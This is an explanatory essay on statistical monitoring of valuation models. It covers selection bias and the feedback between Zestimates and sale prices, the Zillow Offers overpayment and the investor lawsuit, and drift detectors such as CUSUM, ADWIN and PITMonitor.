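When an owner turns down an iBuyer's offer, the house often sells to someone else, and in most states the iBuyer can look up the price. But a lender that refuses an applicant may never find out whether that person would have repaid. In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, Prati and de Faria (2026) point out that a credit model's decisions remove these cases from the data, and that an evaluation based only on the remaining cases can be biased.

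Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose estimated chance of default is above 10%. Its model estimates 4% for salaried applicants and 12% for the self-employed, so it lends only to the salaried. Conditions then improve for small businesses, and the true rate for self-employed applicants drops to 5%. The model still looks accurate in the lender's records, because 4% of the lender's loans default, as predicted. Retraining on those loans would not help, since none of them went to a self-employed borrower.

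The lender finds out when conditions get worse for the people it lends to, because they start to default. But its records don't show which of the applicants it refused would have repaid, and to learn that it would have to lend to some of them. Among 200 self-employed borrowers, it should expect 24 defaults if the old estimate is right and 10 if the new rate applies, a difference too large to put down to chance. The experiment would cost money, though, and would take a year or more to give an answer.

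### When the estimate moves the price

Zillow publishes its estimates of home values, called Zestimates, and buyers and sellers read them. Someone who sees a Zestimate of $330,000 for a house worth $300,000 may ask or bid a little more. Suppose the house sells for $304,500. Zillow uses this price both to retrain its model and to measure the model's accuracy, so it records an error of $25,500. Without the Zestimate, the house would have sold for $300,000 and Zillow would have recorded an error of $30,000.

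Malik and Manzoor turned this feedback loop into a mathematical model:

1. Buyers and sellers combine their own valuation of a house with the published estimate, to which they give a weight α. Their final valuation is (1 − α) × own valuation + α × estimate.
2. The sale price therefore moves, on average, a fraction α of the way towards the estimate.
3. The platform retrains its algorithm on these sale prices.
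4. It also compares estimates with sale prices to calculate its typical error. The result is only 1 − α times what it would have measured if nobody had seen the estimates.
5. People read the smaller error and trust the estimates more. In the model, α = p² / (p² + e²), where p is the typical error in people's own valuations and e is the error the platform reports. The process then starts again with a larger α.

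In their example, homes cost about $1 million, people's own valuations are typically wrong by $10,000, and the platform's first tests show an error of $20,000. People therefore give the platform's estimate a weight of 20%. This shrinks the reported error to $16,000, which raises the weight to 28%. The cycle repeats until the weight settles at 50% and the reported error at $10,000, while the true error is nearly $19,000.

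A better algorithm, with a first reported error of about $14,000, would lead to a worse result because people would come to rely on its estimates completely. Every house would then sell for its estimate, whatever that was, and the platform would report an error of zero.

The model predicts that the published accuracy will be better than the true accuracy, so a company that sets its spread by the published figure would charge too little for its uncertainty. The model does not predict a general housing bubble, because valuations are still too high for some houses and too low for others, and these errors cancel out over the whole market.

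### What Malik and Manzoor measured

Malik and Manzoor also tested the two assumptions behind their model, using data on more than 750,000 homes in and around Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh. The first assumption is that published estimates affect sale prices. When Zillow changes its algorithm, it often recalculates its past estimates too. One Boston home's estimate for January 1, 2020 was $122,000 until an update that February changed it to $148,000. Such revisions show which homes had unusually high or low estimates while they were for sale.

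The researchers matched homes whose estimates had been too high, by 7.1% on average, with similar homes whose estimates had been 7.1% too low. The homes with high estimates sold for 2.2% more. Since the estimates differed by 14.2%, sale prices moved by about 15% of a change in the Zestimate. The figure was around 50% for the cheapest homes and 10% for expensive ones. These results assume that the revised estimates contain no later information about the sales themselves, which outsiders cannot check because the algorithm is secret.

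The second assumption is that estimates follow sale prices. When the average price of the comparable homes shown on Zillow rose by 1%, the Zestimate rose by 0.66% to 0.83%. This establishes that both halves of the loop exist, but not that people's reliance grows and the reported error shrinks as the loop repeats. The model's alarming results come from those two changes.

The closest thing to evidence for that part is a major update that Zillow released on June 15, 2021. Malik and Manzoor compared the three months before it with the three months after. The Zestimate became more accurate, with its average error falling from 4.36% to 3.41%, but the range that Zillow displays around each estimate widened from 22.69% of the home's value to 24.66%. One plausible explanation is that the old ranges were too narrow and the update corrected them. Zillow may also have simply changed how it calculates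 the range, and one update is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Malik and Manzoor say that the update does not confirm their model.

### Do the errors correct themselves?

The main objection to worrying about feedback is that buyers and sellers also visit houses, talk to agents and notice when nobody makes an offer. If an estimate is $30,000 too high and the sale price rises by only 15% of the error, $4,500 enters the training data. Retraining then adds perhaps $3,500 to the estimates for similar homes, and their sale prices rise by about $500. Malik and Manzoor accept that errors in individual estimates fade in this way.

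Fu and colleagues tested the objection and confirmed that the loop exists. They found that a 1% rise in the Zestimate before a home goes on sale raises the asking price by 0.733%. With the asking price held constant, a 1% rise in the updated Zestimate raises the sale price by a further 0.081%. Because both increases are smaller than the 1% rise in the estimate, an error should shrink each time it passes from estimate to price and back.

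Fu and colleagues then simulated 10,000 similar homes and raised the estimates by 20% on average in a single week. Prices jumped and took about 60 weeks to return to normal. They call such disturbances short-lived, which is true for a family that moves once in ten years, but an iBuyer that holds houses for 100 days could buy and resell four times before prices returned to normal.

How quickly errors fade in practice is uncertain, because the two studies found effects of very different strength, though both used changes to Zillow's algorithm in the same three cities. Asking prices followed only about 10% of a change in the Zestimate in Malik and Manzoor's data, compared with 73% in Fu and colleagues'. Sale prices usually stay close to asking prices, so if the larger figure is right, they might follow around three quarters of an error that affects a whole market. It would then take about a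 dozen rounds of sales and retraining for a 20% error to fall below 1%. If sale prices followed only 15% of the error, it would take two rounds.

Fu and colleagues also used the start of the pandemic as a real test. They picked postcodes where homes already on the market in March 2020 sold for surprisingly high or low prices, then followed homes listed there later. Between May and August, asking prices were 4% to 5% higher in the postcodes with surprisingly high sale prices than in those with surprisingly low ones. From September, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The gap in Zestimates faded less clearly, from 5.6% at the start to 4.0% in November and December, when the margin of error included zero.

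*Modeling the Feedback of AI Price Estimations on Actual Market Values* (2024) raises another difficulty because the pandemic came from outside the feedback loop. Buyers knew about it and could adjust, whereas nobody announces an algorithm's mistake. Fu and colleagues' simulation partly addresses this, since its disturbance began in the estimates themselves.

The two studies disagree mainly about whether reliance stays constant. Fu and colleagues' simulation keeps it fixed, so errors must fade. Malik and Manzoor let it grow as the reported error shrinks, which means a local error, such as a 5% overvaluation of mid-sized houses in one neighbourhood, could last for one to three years. They expect that experts or a new version of the algorithm would eventually correct it. Their finding that reliance varied with the width of the displayed range gives their assumption some support, but neither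 study followed reliance long enough to see whether it grows.

Feedback as strong as Malik and Manzoor measured is a modest problem for a company watching for drift. If demand fell by 10% and the published estimates did not change, sale prices would at first fall by about 8.5%, so the model's recorded error would be about 15% too small. By comparison, selection concealed two thirds of the fall in the earlier example.

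An iBuyer can lose money when a house's price reflects a popular estimate rather than its true value, because the estimate can change while the company owns the house. Fu and colleagues note that Zillow's updates come without warning for ordinary users and change most estimates at once. If an update cuts the published estimate for a $300,000 house by 7%, and the sale price falls by 15% of that cut, the house will resell for about $3,000 less than the company expected. The company would lose a fifth of iBuyers' typical gross gain even though what buyers want from a house hasn't changed.

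## Zillow Offers: model error or management decision

Zillow began buying and reselling homes in April 2018 through a business called Zillow Offers. In November 2021 it announced that it would close the business because it had paid more for thousands of homes than it expected to get back. The company blamed its inability to forecast house prices. Investors who sued it allege that managers, behind on their purchase targets, had raised offers above the model's prices. The cause of the losses affects what a company should monitor, because a check on the model alone would miss an error that managers added afterwards.

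### How Zillow priced a home

Jeremy Jaeger, the investor who leads the lawsuit, described the pricing process in the *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022). When an owner asked for an offer, Zillow's pricing staff usually started with the Zestimate and adjusted it. Further models estimated how long the home would take to sell and how much its value would change in the meantime. The resulting estimate of the resale price became the initial offer. After an inspection, Zillow deducted repair costs and made a final offer. The owner could then close within seven days or wait up to 90.

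In February 2021 Zillow began using the Zestimate as its initial cash offer on some homes, and by June about 900,000 homes in 23 markets qualified. But the Zestimate estimates only a home's current value. On the November 2 earnings call (Zillow Group, 2021), Rich Barton, then the chief executive, said the business had depended on accurately forecasting prices three to six months ahead.

Zillow meant to earn its money from fees, not resale profits. A large resale profit would suggest that it had underpaid the owner, and other owners might then sell elsewhere. So the guardrail it set in advance and announced to investors limited profits as well as losses. The average return per home was supposed to stay within 200 basis points of break-even, which is $8,000 either way on a $400,000 home. Zillow calculated this return on the homes it sold each quarter, after renovation, holding and selling costs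 but before interest.

### From excess profit to closure

| Quarter | Return per home sold, in basis points | Homes bought |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2020 | +668 | 1,789 |
| Q1 2021 | +549 | 1,856 |
| Q2 2021 | +576 | 3,805 |
| Q3 2021 | (write-down of $304 million) | 9,680 |
| Q4 2021 | −500 to −700 (company forecast) | 8,594 |

For three quarters in a row, the return was far above the upper limit. In May 2021 Allen Parker, the chief financial officer, told investors that the strong housing market had temporarily raised the return. He also said that purchases were behind plan and that Zillow was refining its models to catch up with rising prices. In August the company reported that purchases had doubled, which it attributed to better pricing models.

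The first public warning came on October 4 from analysts at RBC Capital Markets, who studied listings around Phoenix and concluded that Zillow had overpaid for a meaningful number of homes. On October 18 Zillow stopped signing new contracts for the rest of the year, citing a backlog of renovations. Two weeks later KeyBanc, another investment bank, reported that Zillow was offering 66% of its homes for less than it had paid. On November 2 Zillow announced that it would close Zillow Offers and cut about a quarter of its staff. It still bought 8,594 homes in the fourth quarter because it had already signed the contracts.

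Published totals for the losses differ. In its results that day, Zillow Group (2021) reported a write-down of about $304 million on homes it had overpaid for in the third quarter. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had yet to buy. Jaeger's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) adds the top of that forecast to the write-down to get "over $568 million". The home-buying segment lost $422 million before tax in the third quarter and $539 million in the first nine months of 2021, but those figures also include the segment's other costs. Zillow expected the closure itself to cost another $175 million to $230 million.

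The write-down comes to about $31,000 a home when spread over the 9,680 homes Zillow bought that quarter. That figure includes more than overpayment, because accountants compare what a company has spent on a home with the expected sale price minus selling costs.

### Zillow's explanation

Barton said on the call that Zillow had been unable to forecast prices accurately "in both directions", and that its errors had been far more volatile than it had thought possible. According to Parker, prices rose faster than forecast in early 2021, and after a good first quarter Zillow decided to buy homes faster. Prices kept rising in the second half of the year, but much more slowly. Parker agreed with an analyst on the call that most house price indices were still going up. Zillow had therefore lost money in a rising market, because it had paid prices that assumed faster growth than occurred.

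Barton had reasons for closing Zillow Offers besides forecast accuracy. He thought Zillow could solve its forecasting problems in most markets, but the business would have to be much larger to make consistent profits, and a similar error at 10 or 20 times the size could endanger the whole company. Only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer had sold to Zillow, and some of the others were annoyed. The closure is therefore weak evidence that the model couldn't be fixed.

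### The alleged overlays

The Jaeger complaint relies on press reports and five unnamed former employees. They describe a 2021 campaign called Project Ketchup, a pun on catching up with Opendoor. According to a former senior data scientist, Zillow added an overlay of about 400 basis points to its offers around the start of June. The data scientist believed that by July, overlays were raising offers by an average of 700 to 800 basis points across all markets.

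A former acquisitions analyst said the Offer Calibration System began adding money to offers around March. It affected about 10% of offers at first and 90% by September. The analyst once valued a home at $800,000 and saw the spreadsheet add $75,000 in a field that analysts could not change. When analysts complained, the machine-learning team replied that the amounts were correct.

No court has tested these allegations at trial. The average of 7% to 8% comes from one person's recollection. The Wall Street Journal, which the complaint quotes, reported that a single add-on could raise an offer by as much as 7%. Both figures could be right if Zillow applied several add-ons to the same offer.

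It is also unclear how far the add-ons were a management decision. The analyst believed, without a specific basis, that they represented the machine-learning team's forecast of a home's value 60 to 90 days later. If so, a model produced part of the overlay. The data scientist, however, said that Zillow left its algorithms alone and that the pricing team chose the overlays.

Zillow's defence has become more specific since 2021. In Zillow Group's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), which asked the Supreme Court to hear its case, its lawyers wrote that the company had made adjustments to avoid offering too little during unprecedented price rises. When price growth slowed in the summer of 2021, those adjustments "began to overshoot the mark". The lawyers denied fraud and, as KSL's *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action* reported, described Zillow Offers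 as a business decision that did not work out.

Both sides now accept that Zillow adjusted its prices upwards and paid too much. They dispute whether it was trying to follow the market or to buy more homes regardless of the market.

### Why the same overlay can help and then hurt

An invented example shows how Zillow's account could be true even if managers overrode the model. A house is worth $400,000 when the company makes its offer, and the model always forecasts 2% growth before resale. The company pays the forecast price plus any overlay. The example leaves out fees, repairs and other costs.

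| | Spring, no overlay | Spring, 5% overlay | Autumn, 5% overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price paid | $408,000 | $428,400 | $428,400 |
| Actual growth before resale | 8% | 8% | 2% |
| Resale price | $432,000 | $432,000 | $408,000 |
| Gain or loss | +$24,000 | +$3,600 | −$20,400 |
| Return on price paid | +5.9% | +0.8% | −4.8% |

In spring the model's forecast is too low, and the overlay brings the return back within a guardrail of plus or minus 2%. By autumn the forecast is exactly right, but the company loses nearly 5% because it is still using the overlay.

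Zillow's guardrail had the same weakness. A return of 549 basis points was good evidence that recent bids had been too low, but not of how fast prices would be growing when the next homes came up for resale. A correction for a model that undervalues homes as they stand can stay in place, but a correction for prices growing faster than forecast has to shrink as soon as growth slows. According to the two former employees, Zillow did not shrink its correction. The data scientist did not think Zillow had removed the overlay in August, when purchases were catching up with the target, and the analyst saw add-ons until November.

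### Weighing the two explanations

The model really was wrong in early 2021. Jaeger's own sources say that Zillow's managers concluded it was underestimating price growth. Yet in March Jeremy Wacksman, the chief operating officer, said that when owners turned down an offer, their homes sold for virtually the same amount. Those owners had probably sold soon afterwards, so the comparison tested Zillow's estimate of value today. Zillow's own resales came months later, after prices had risen further. This points to the growth forecast as the weak part. (Because owners are more likely to refuse low offers, a close match among refusals could even mean that Zillow was already slightly overvaluing the homes it bought.)

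The overlays were large enough to explain much of the fall in Zillow's return per home, which dropped by about 11 to 13 percentage points between the second quarter and the forecast for the fourth. If overlays added 7 to 8 points to the prices Zillow paid, they account for between just over half and three quarters of that fall. This calculation is rough, because the homes Zillow managed to buy may have had larger overlays than the average offer, and the data scientist's figure may be wrong.

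Jaeger's *Brief in Opposition* says that Zillow admitted to an error rate of up to 7%, about the same as the overlays. The match proves little, because the 7% Barton gave was the worst expected loss per home after costs, not an error in the price.

Purchases rose by more than 150% from the second quarter to the third, which also fits the investors' account. The June update of the Zestimate could have contributed, but Zillow expected it to make only about 30% more homes eligible for an immediate cash offer.

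Some of the employees' evidence is weaker than it sounds. The acquisitions analyst reviewed homes that had not sold after 60 or 90 days and always concluded that they would have sold at the analyst's own price, without the add-on. But Zillow had chosen those homes for review because they had not sold, and the analyst was judging their own valuations, which counted towards their accuracy score.

Neither explanation covers the renovation backlog. Former employees said Zillow cut its rates for contractors and reduced the work on each home, and one put the average job at about $4,500, down from between $8,000 and $10,000. Contractors began to turn down jobs, so homes stood empty. Business Insider, which the complaint also quotes, reported a holding cost of about $225 a day per home. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order* (2024) mentions a plan to sell some 7,000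 homes for roughly $2.8 billion, or about $400,000 each. A 60-day delay would therefore cost about $13,500 per home, or 3.4% of that price. Part of this cost is interest, which Zillow excluded from its return, but the delay also exposed each home to the slowing market for longer.

The evidence suggests that the model's growth forecast started the trouble and that the correction caused most of the loss. This conclusion holds only if the overlays were roughly as large as the data scientist remembered. If they averaged 2% or 3%, slower growth and the backlog would have to explain most of the loss, and Zillow's original explanation would be much more plausible.

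### How Opendoor and Offerpad fared

Zillow's main rivals were buying homes in the same national market. Jaeger's lawyers point out that when Zillow paused in October 2021, competitors announced that they were still open for business. Opendoor reported buying about 15,000 homes in the third quarter of 2021, over 50% more than Zillow, and making a gross profit of about $200 million. Offerpad, a smaller iBuyer, ended 2021 with a small profit.

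The slowdown in price growth therefore did not make every large iBuyer unprofitable that autumn. This is evidence against blaming the market alone, but it doesn't show that overlays were to blame. The companies bought different homes in a different mix of cities, and a rival without Zillow's backlog could resell before growth slowed further. Some of the profits also came from homes bought in the spring, and almost any spring offer would have looked cheap a few months later.

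Barton's fear of growing larger gained more support in 2022, when mortgage rates rose sharply and buyers withdrew. Opendoor lost about $1.4 billion that year, including $928 million in the third quarter, and Offerpad lost about $149 million. Zillow had left before this downturn. Its decision to stop may have been sound even if its account of the 2021 losses was incomplete.

Opendoor survived but became much smaller, selling about 21,700 homes in 2021 and about 11,700 in 2025. Its buying has since picked up again. In the second quarter of 2026 alone, it signed contracts to buy more than half as many homes as it sold in all of 2025. Offerpad also shrank and was still losing money in 2024.

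### The lawsuit

Jaeger's case concerned what Zillow told investors. In August 2021 the company attributed its record purchases to better pricing models, without mentioning overlays. Judge Thomas Zilly let the case go ahead on all but one of the challenged statements, according to Law Street Media's *Zillow Offers Securities Suit to Proceed After One Claim Dismissed*. In August 2024 the court certified a class, so Jaeger could sue on behalf of everyone who bought Zillow shares between August 5 and November 2, 2021 and lost money as a result.

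The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the class certification on September 26, 2025. It refused to rehear the case in January 2026, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Zillow Group, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Jeremy Jaeger* (2026). The Supreme Court declined to review the decision on October 5, according to RISMedia's *Court Report* (2026).

Just over three weeks later, on October 28, Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million in cash, Stempel (2026) reported in *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*. The company admitted no wrongdoing and expected insurance to cover about $48 million, according to Stempel. Zillow Group (2026) recorded a cost of $165 million after insurance in its third-quarter results. The settlement still needed court approval when Bishop (2026) described it in *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*.

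None of these rulings settles why Zillow overpaid. The appeals were about whether its statements had affected the share price. The people who set the overlays might have had to explain them at a trial that had been due to start in September 2027, but it will not take place if the judge approves the settlement.

### Monitoring that would have caught each failure

To catch a wrong forecast of price growth, Zillow needed to compare the growth built into its offers with the growth in newly agreed prices. It could also have revalued every home it owned or had under contract each week and compared the new value with the purchase price. RBC and KeyBanc did a rough version of this from public listings. Zillow had the same information for each home as soon as it set a list price, well before the sale.

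These checks would also have revealed overpayment caused by overlays, but Zillow needed a separate record of each step from the model's value to the final offer to identify the cause. That record would have shown a rise in the average overlay from 4% to 8%, or in the share of offers with an add-on from 10% to 90%, on the day it happened. A drift test on the Zestimate alone would probably have shown no problem. Malik and Manzoor found that the Zestimate's average error fell after the June 2021 update, while the overlays were allegedly growing.

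The rise in acceptances was also a warning, whichever problem caused it. Zillow noticed the rise, but in August 2021 Parker told investors it was a result of the improved models.

The guardrail reacted too slowly because it covered only homes that had already sold. When Zillow published the second-quarter return of +576 basis points on August 5, the overlays had allegedly reached their full size, but Zillow had bought most of the homes in that figure before the overlays began. By then it was buying about 105 homes a day. If it had applied the same limits to the homes it was buying, using current forecasts of their resale prices, the forecast return could have dropped below −200 basis points before Zillow made most of those purchases. The backlog needed a simpler measure, the number of days between buying a home and listing it.

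## Detecting drift from realised prices

Zillow's guardrail reacted late, but sale prices are still the best evidence of whether a valuation model works. Once they arrive, drift is hard to tell from chance, because even a sound model will value houses too high in some weeks. A company that reacts to every such week will keep interrupting a good model, but if it waits until it is certain, it will overpay for many houses first.

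### The trap of repeated testing

Suppose 25 houses that a model has valued sell each week. The model is sound, so its percentage errors average zero, and they are independent with a standard deviation of 5%. Each week's average error then has a standard deviation of 5%/√25 = 1%, known as its standard error. Every Monday an analyst raises the alarm if last week's average error was above +1.64%. This is a 5% test, because a sound model exceeds that limit in one week out of 20.

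A single test of this kind is reasonable, but a sound model has only about a 7% chance (0.95⁵²) of passing all 52 tests in a year. The analyst therefore has about a 93% chance of raising at least one false alarm.

Testing more often produces more false alarms. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, studied AI models that grade the output of other AI systems. A common practice there is to repeat a test at the 5% significance level on a rolling window whenever a new score arrives. This raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. In streams with a real change, 16 of the 60 detections came before the change had happened. Using all the data since launch doesn't solve the problem. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 10%, recalculated on the full record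 after each observation. The share of runs with a false alarm soon passed 10%.

A stricter test raises fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect drift. If the analyst divides the 5% chance of a false alarm among the year's 52 tests, the limit rises to +3.1% and a false alarm occurs about once in 20 years. But if the model starts to overvalue houses by 1%, fewer than 2% of weekly results will exceed the new limit, so the analyst will take more than a year on average to detect the problem.

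### Adding up small errors

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, avoids this by carrying evidence over from one week to the next. The analyst keeps a score, S, and updates it every week:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k)

Here z_t is the week's average error divided by its standard error, so if the standard error is 1%, an average error of +1% gives z = 1. The allowance k pulls the score down while the model is sound. Analysts usually set it to half the drift they most want to catch, measured in standard errors. Because the score cannot fall below zero, a run of low valuations does not build up a negative score that would hide later overvaluation. The analyst raises the alarm when S_t exceeds a limit, h.

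In the invented weeks below, k is 0.5, h is 5 and the model starts to overvalue houses in week 3:

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (%) | 0.2 | −0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Score | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 5.5 |

The alarm comes in week 10, although no single week would have failed even the 5% test.

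SAS, a statistical software company, publishes tables of how long a CUSUM takes on average to raise an alarm. The table below compares its figures for k = 0.5 and h = 5 with those for the two weekly tests. All the figures are for one-sided tests that check only for overvaluation.

| Monitor | Weeks to a false alarm | Weeks to detect 1% drift | Weeks to detect 3% drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly test at 5% | 20 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
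| Weekly test at 5%/52 | 1,040 | 56 | 2.2 |
| CUSUM | 931 | 10.4 | 2.6 |

CUSUM raises about as few false alarms as the strict test but detects the small drift in a fifth of the time. It is slightly slower to detect the large drift, because a single bad week is then almost enough evidence. A company that also wants to know when its offers are too low can keep a second score using −z_t. Running both scores halves the average time to a false alarm, to 465 weeks, and leaves the detection times unchanged.

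A false alarm can come at any time, even if the average wait for one is 931 weeks, or about 18 years. In a simulation by SigmaXL, another statistics package, a CUSUM with an average of about 370 periods to a false alarm had a median of only 255. With an average of 931 weeks, the chance of a false alarm in a given year is about 5%, compared with 93% for the weekly test.

### What the outcome delay adds

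Suppose each price becomes known 12 weeks after the valuation, and the drift affects only houses valued after it begins, as when a rival starts to attract the owners of sound houses. For the first 12 weeks of the drift, the incoming prices are for houses valued before it began, so they look normal. The alarm comes after an average of 22.4 weeks for a 1% drift and 14.6 weeks for a 3% drift.

If the company buys 25 houses a week at about $300,000 each, it will have bought 560 of them before it detects the 1% drift, and overpaid by $1.7 million. It will catch the 3% drift after only 365 purchases but will have overpaid by $3.3 million. A better detector would hardly reduce the $3.3 million, because 12 of the 14.6 weeks before detection are the wait between buying a house and learning its resale price. A general fall in prices shows up sooner, since houses bought before the fall also resell for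 less than the model forecast.

### When the assumptions fail

These figures depend on the analyst knowing how variable the errors are. If their standard deviation is 10% instead of 5%, every z_t is twice as variable as the analyst thinks. That has the same effect as halving both k and h, and according to SAS's table, false alarms then come every 27 weeks. A market that becomes more volatile can therefore set off a CUSUM repeatedly even though valuations are still right on average.

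Errors that move together have a similar effect. A rise in mortgage rates may lower all 25 of a week's prices, and the next week's too, so the sales contain less independent information than their number suggests. *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (Heinrichs, 2023) estimates how strongly successive errors are related and raises the alarm limit accordingly.

Adverse selection keeps the average error on a company's own purchases above zero even in a normal market (5.3% in the earlier example). The analyst has to subtract this normal error before calculating z_t, or the CUSUM will raise an alarm almost immediately. Selection also makes a market fall harder to detect. In that example, a 3% fall raised the error on purchases by only about one percentage point. With a standard error of 1%, the company would need about ten weeks of resales to detect the fall, compared with fewer than three if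 the error rose by the full three points. This is another reason to test the model on other people's sales too.

### Detectors from machine learning

Machine-learning libraries offer several drift detectors, which differ mainly in what they compare. The Page–Hinkley test is closely related to CUSUM, but it compares each error with the average of the errors so far instead of a normal level that the analyst supplies. This is convenient for a new model, but a slow drift also raises the average, which partly hides the drift.

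The Drift Detection Method (DDM) compares a model's current error rate with the lowest rate it has reached and signals drift when the difference exceeds three standard deviations. It counts each prediction only as right or wrong, so a property company must first define a wrong valuation, for example as one more than 10% too high. With that threshold, DDM would not detect that a model which used to overvalue some houses by 12% now overvalues the same ones by 25%, because both errors count as wrong.

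ADWIN (adaptive windowing) keeps a window of recent errors and splits it into an older and a newer part at many points. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, it reports drift and drops the older errors. Otherwise the window grows. The analyst doesn't have to choose in advance how far back to look, which helps when some changes take days and others take months.

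### An alarm with a lifetime guarantee

A CUSUM that runs for long enough will eventually raise a false alarm. An anytime-valid test instead limits the probability that a sound model ever sets one off, however often and however long the analyst looks. The method of Podkopaev and Ramdas has five steps, shown here with invented figures:

1. **Choose a loss between 0 and 1.** A sale might count as 1 if the model overvalued the house by more than 10%, and as 0 otherwise. The guarantee needs a limit on how much one sale can matter, and money losses may have none.
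2. **Estimate the nominal risk**, the average loss in normal conditions. If the model overvalued 107 of 1,000 held-out sales by that much, the estimate is 10.7%. The true rate may be higher, so the analyst adds a margin of √(ln(1/0.025) / (2 × 1,000)), or 4.3 percentage points, for an upper bound of 15%.
3. **Set the tolerated increase.** With 5 points, the limit becomes 20%.
4. **Calculate the running risk**, the average loss since monitoring began, whenever prices arrive, and subtract a margin to get a lower bound. This margin has to be wide enough to hold at every check at once.
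5. **Raise the alarm** when the lower bound on the running risk exceeds the 20% limit.

The upper bound has a 2.5% chance of being too low, and the lower bound has a 2.5% chance of ever being too high, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The method also works when outcomes come late and in batches, though it cannot react until they arrive.

The tolerated increase prevents alarms about changes too small to matter. Heinrichs points out that with enough data, a test will detect a fall in accuracy from 95% to 94.99%, which nobody would consider a reason to replace a model. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested their method on a network that reads handwritten digits, distorting the images in several ways and tolerating a 10-point rise in the error rate. Only shifting the digits reliably set off the alarm, although those images look the least damaged to a person. A test for any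 change in the inputs would probably have flagged all of the distortions.

How soon the alarm comes depends on the width of the margin. Suppose drift raises the share of badly overvalued houses to 30%. A crude margin, which divides the 2.5% allowance among all future weekly checks, takes 21 weeks to shrink below the 10 points that separate 30% from the limit. Margins derived from betting are narrower. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use the betting directly. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets on each sale that the loss rate is above the limit:

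new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × (loss − 0.20))

The gambler can use past sales, but not the next one, to choose the bet size, λ. With λ = 0.625, each badly overvalued house multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.5, and each other sale multiplies it by 0.875. If the true rate is 20%, the bet is fair, because 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 1. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning $1 into $40 is at most one in 40, so an alarm at $40 stays within the same 2.5% allowance. If the true rate is 30%, ten typical sales multiply the wealth by 1.5³ × 0.875⁷, or about 1.33. At that rate, $1 grows to $40 after about 130 sales, which takes just over five weeks at 25 sales a week.

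### Drift after a long quiet period

The guarantee can delay the detection of drift. If the model works normally for a year and the loss rate then jumps to 30%, the running risk takes another 48 weeks to reach 20% because it still includes the good year, and its lower bound takes longer. A gambler who has placed the same bet all year will also have lost nearly all their money by the time the drift begins.

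Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every time step and raising the alarm when any test does. This removes the old data's influence but gives up the lifetime guarantee. The average time to a false alarm is then guaranteed only to be at least one divided by each test's error probability, which is 20 weeks for weekly tests at 5%. To match the CUSUM's 931 weeks, each test would have to run at about 0.1%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) also addresses detecting a harmful change at an unknown date. Its method's expected detection delay is shorter when the loss increases more, as with CUSUM.

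The method is easy to try because the software library MAPIE includes a worked example. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to cases where only a few outcomes are available.

### PITMonitor

The methods so far watch an average, so they can miss a rise in volatility that leaves the average error at zero. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, presents PITMonitor, an anytime-valid test of whether a model's stated probabilities still fit the outcomes as well as they used to. It needs a model that gives a probability for every possible price, and works as follows:

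1. When a house sells, the monitor calculates how much of the predicted probability lay below the actual price. If the model predicted $300,000 with a standard deviation of $15,000 and the house sold for $285,000, the answer is 16%. Statisticians call this number the probability integral transform, or PIT.
2. The monitor ranks the new PIT among all the earlier ones. While nothing changes, every rank is equally likely, even if the model has always been biased.
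3. It bets on where the next rank will fall, using a histogram of past ranks. If the model starts to overvalue houses, low ranks become common and the bets begin to pay.
4. It adds a small new stake at every observation, because nobody knows when drift will start. Its wealth is M_t = e_t × (M_(t−1) + w_t), where e_t is the payoff for each dollar bet and the new stake w_t is 1/(t(t + 1)). All the stakes together add up to $1.
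5. It raises the alarm when the wealth reaches $20, which limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm to 5%.

Farran compared PITMonitor with seven standard detectors on 10,000 artificial data streams, each with 2,500 observations before the drift and 2,500 after it. In the local scenario, the drift began in part of the data and spread in three stages.

| Detector | False alarm before the drift | Delay, sudden drift | Delay, gradual drift | Delay, local drift |
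|---|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 77 | 189 | 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 27 | 27 | 115 |
| DDM | 9.2% | 405 | 666 | 2,050 |

The delays are measured in observations and averaged over the streams where the detector found the drift. PITMonitor and ADWIN each found the drift in every stream where that detector had not already raised a false alarm. DDM found the local drift in only 22% of streams.

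ADWIN did better than PITMonitor on every measure. PITMonitor's advantage is that it guarantees a limit on false alarms over the whole stream, while ADWIN limits them only within each window, so the total can grow as the stream gets longer. A test with 2,500 observations before the drift gives little idea of how many false alarms ADWIN would raise over 100,000. But a company that expects to replace its model every year may reasonably prefer ADWIN because it detects drift faster.

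The Page–Hinkley test raised a false alarm in 99.6% of streams. This is probably due more to its settings than its design, because Farran ran every standard detector with its software defaults. When Li carefully calibrated the same test on other data, it stayed within its false-alarm limit but detected one real change only 8% of the time.

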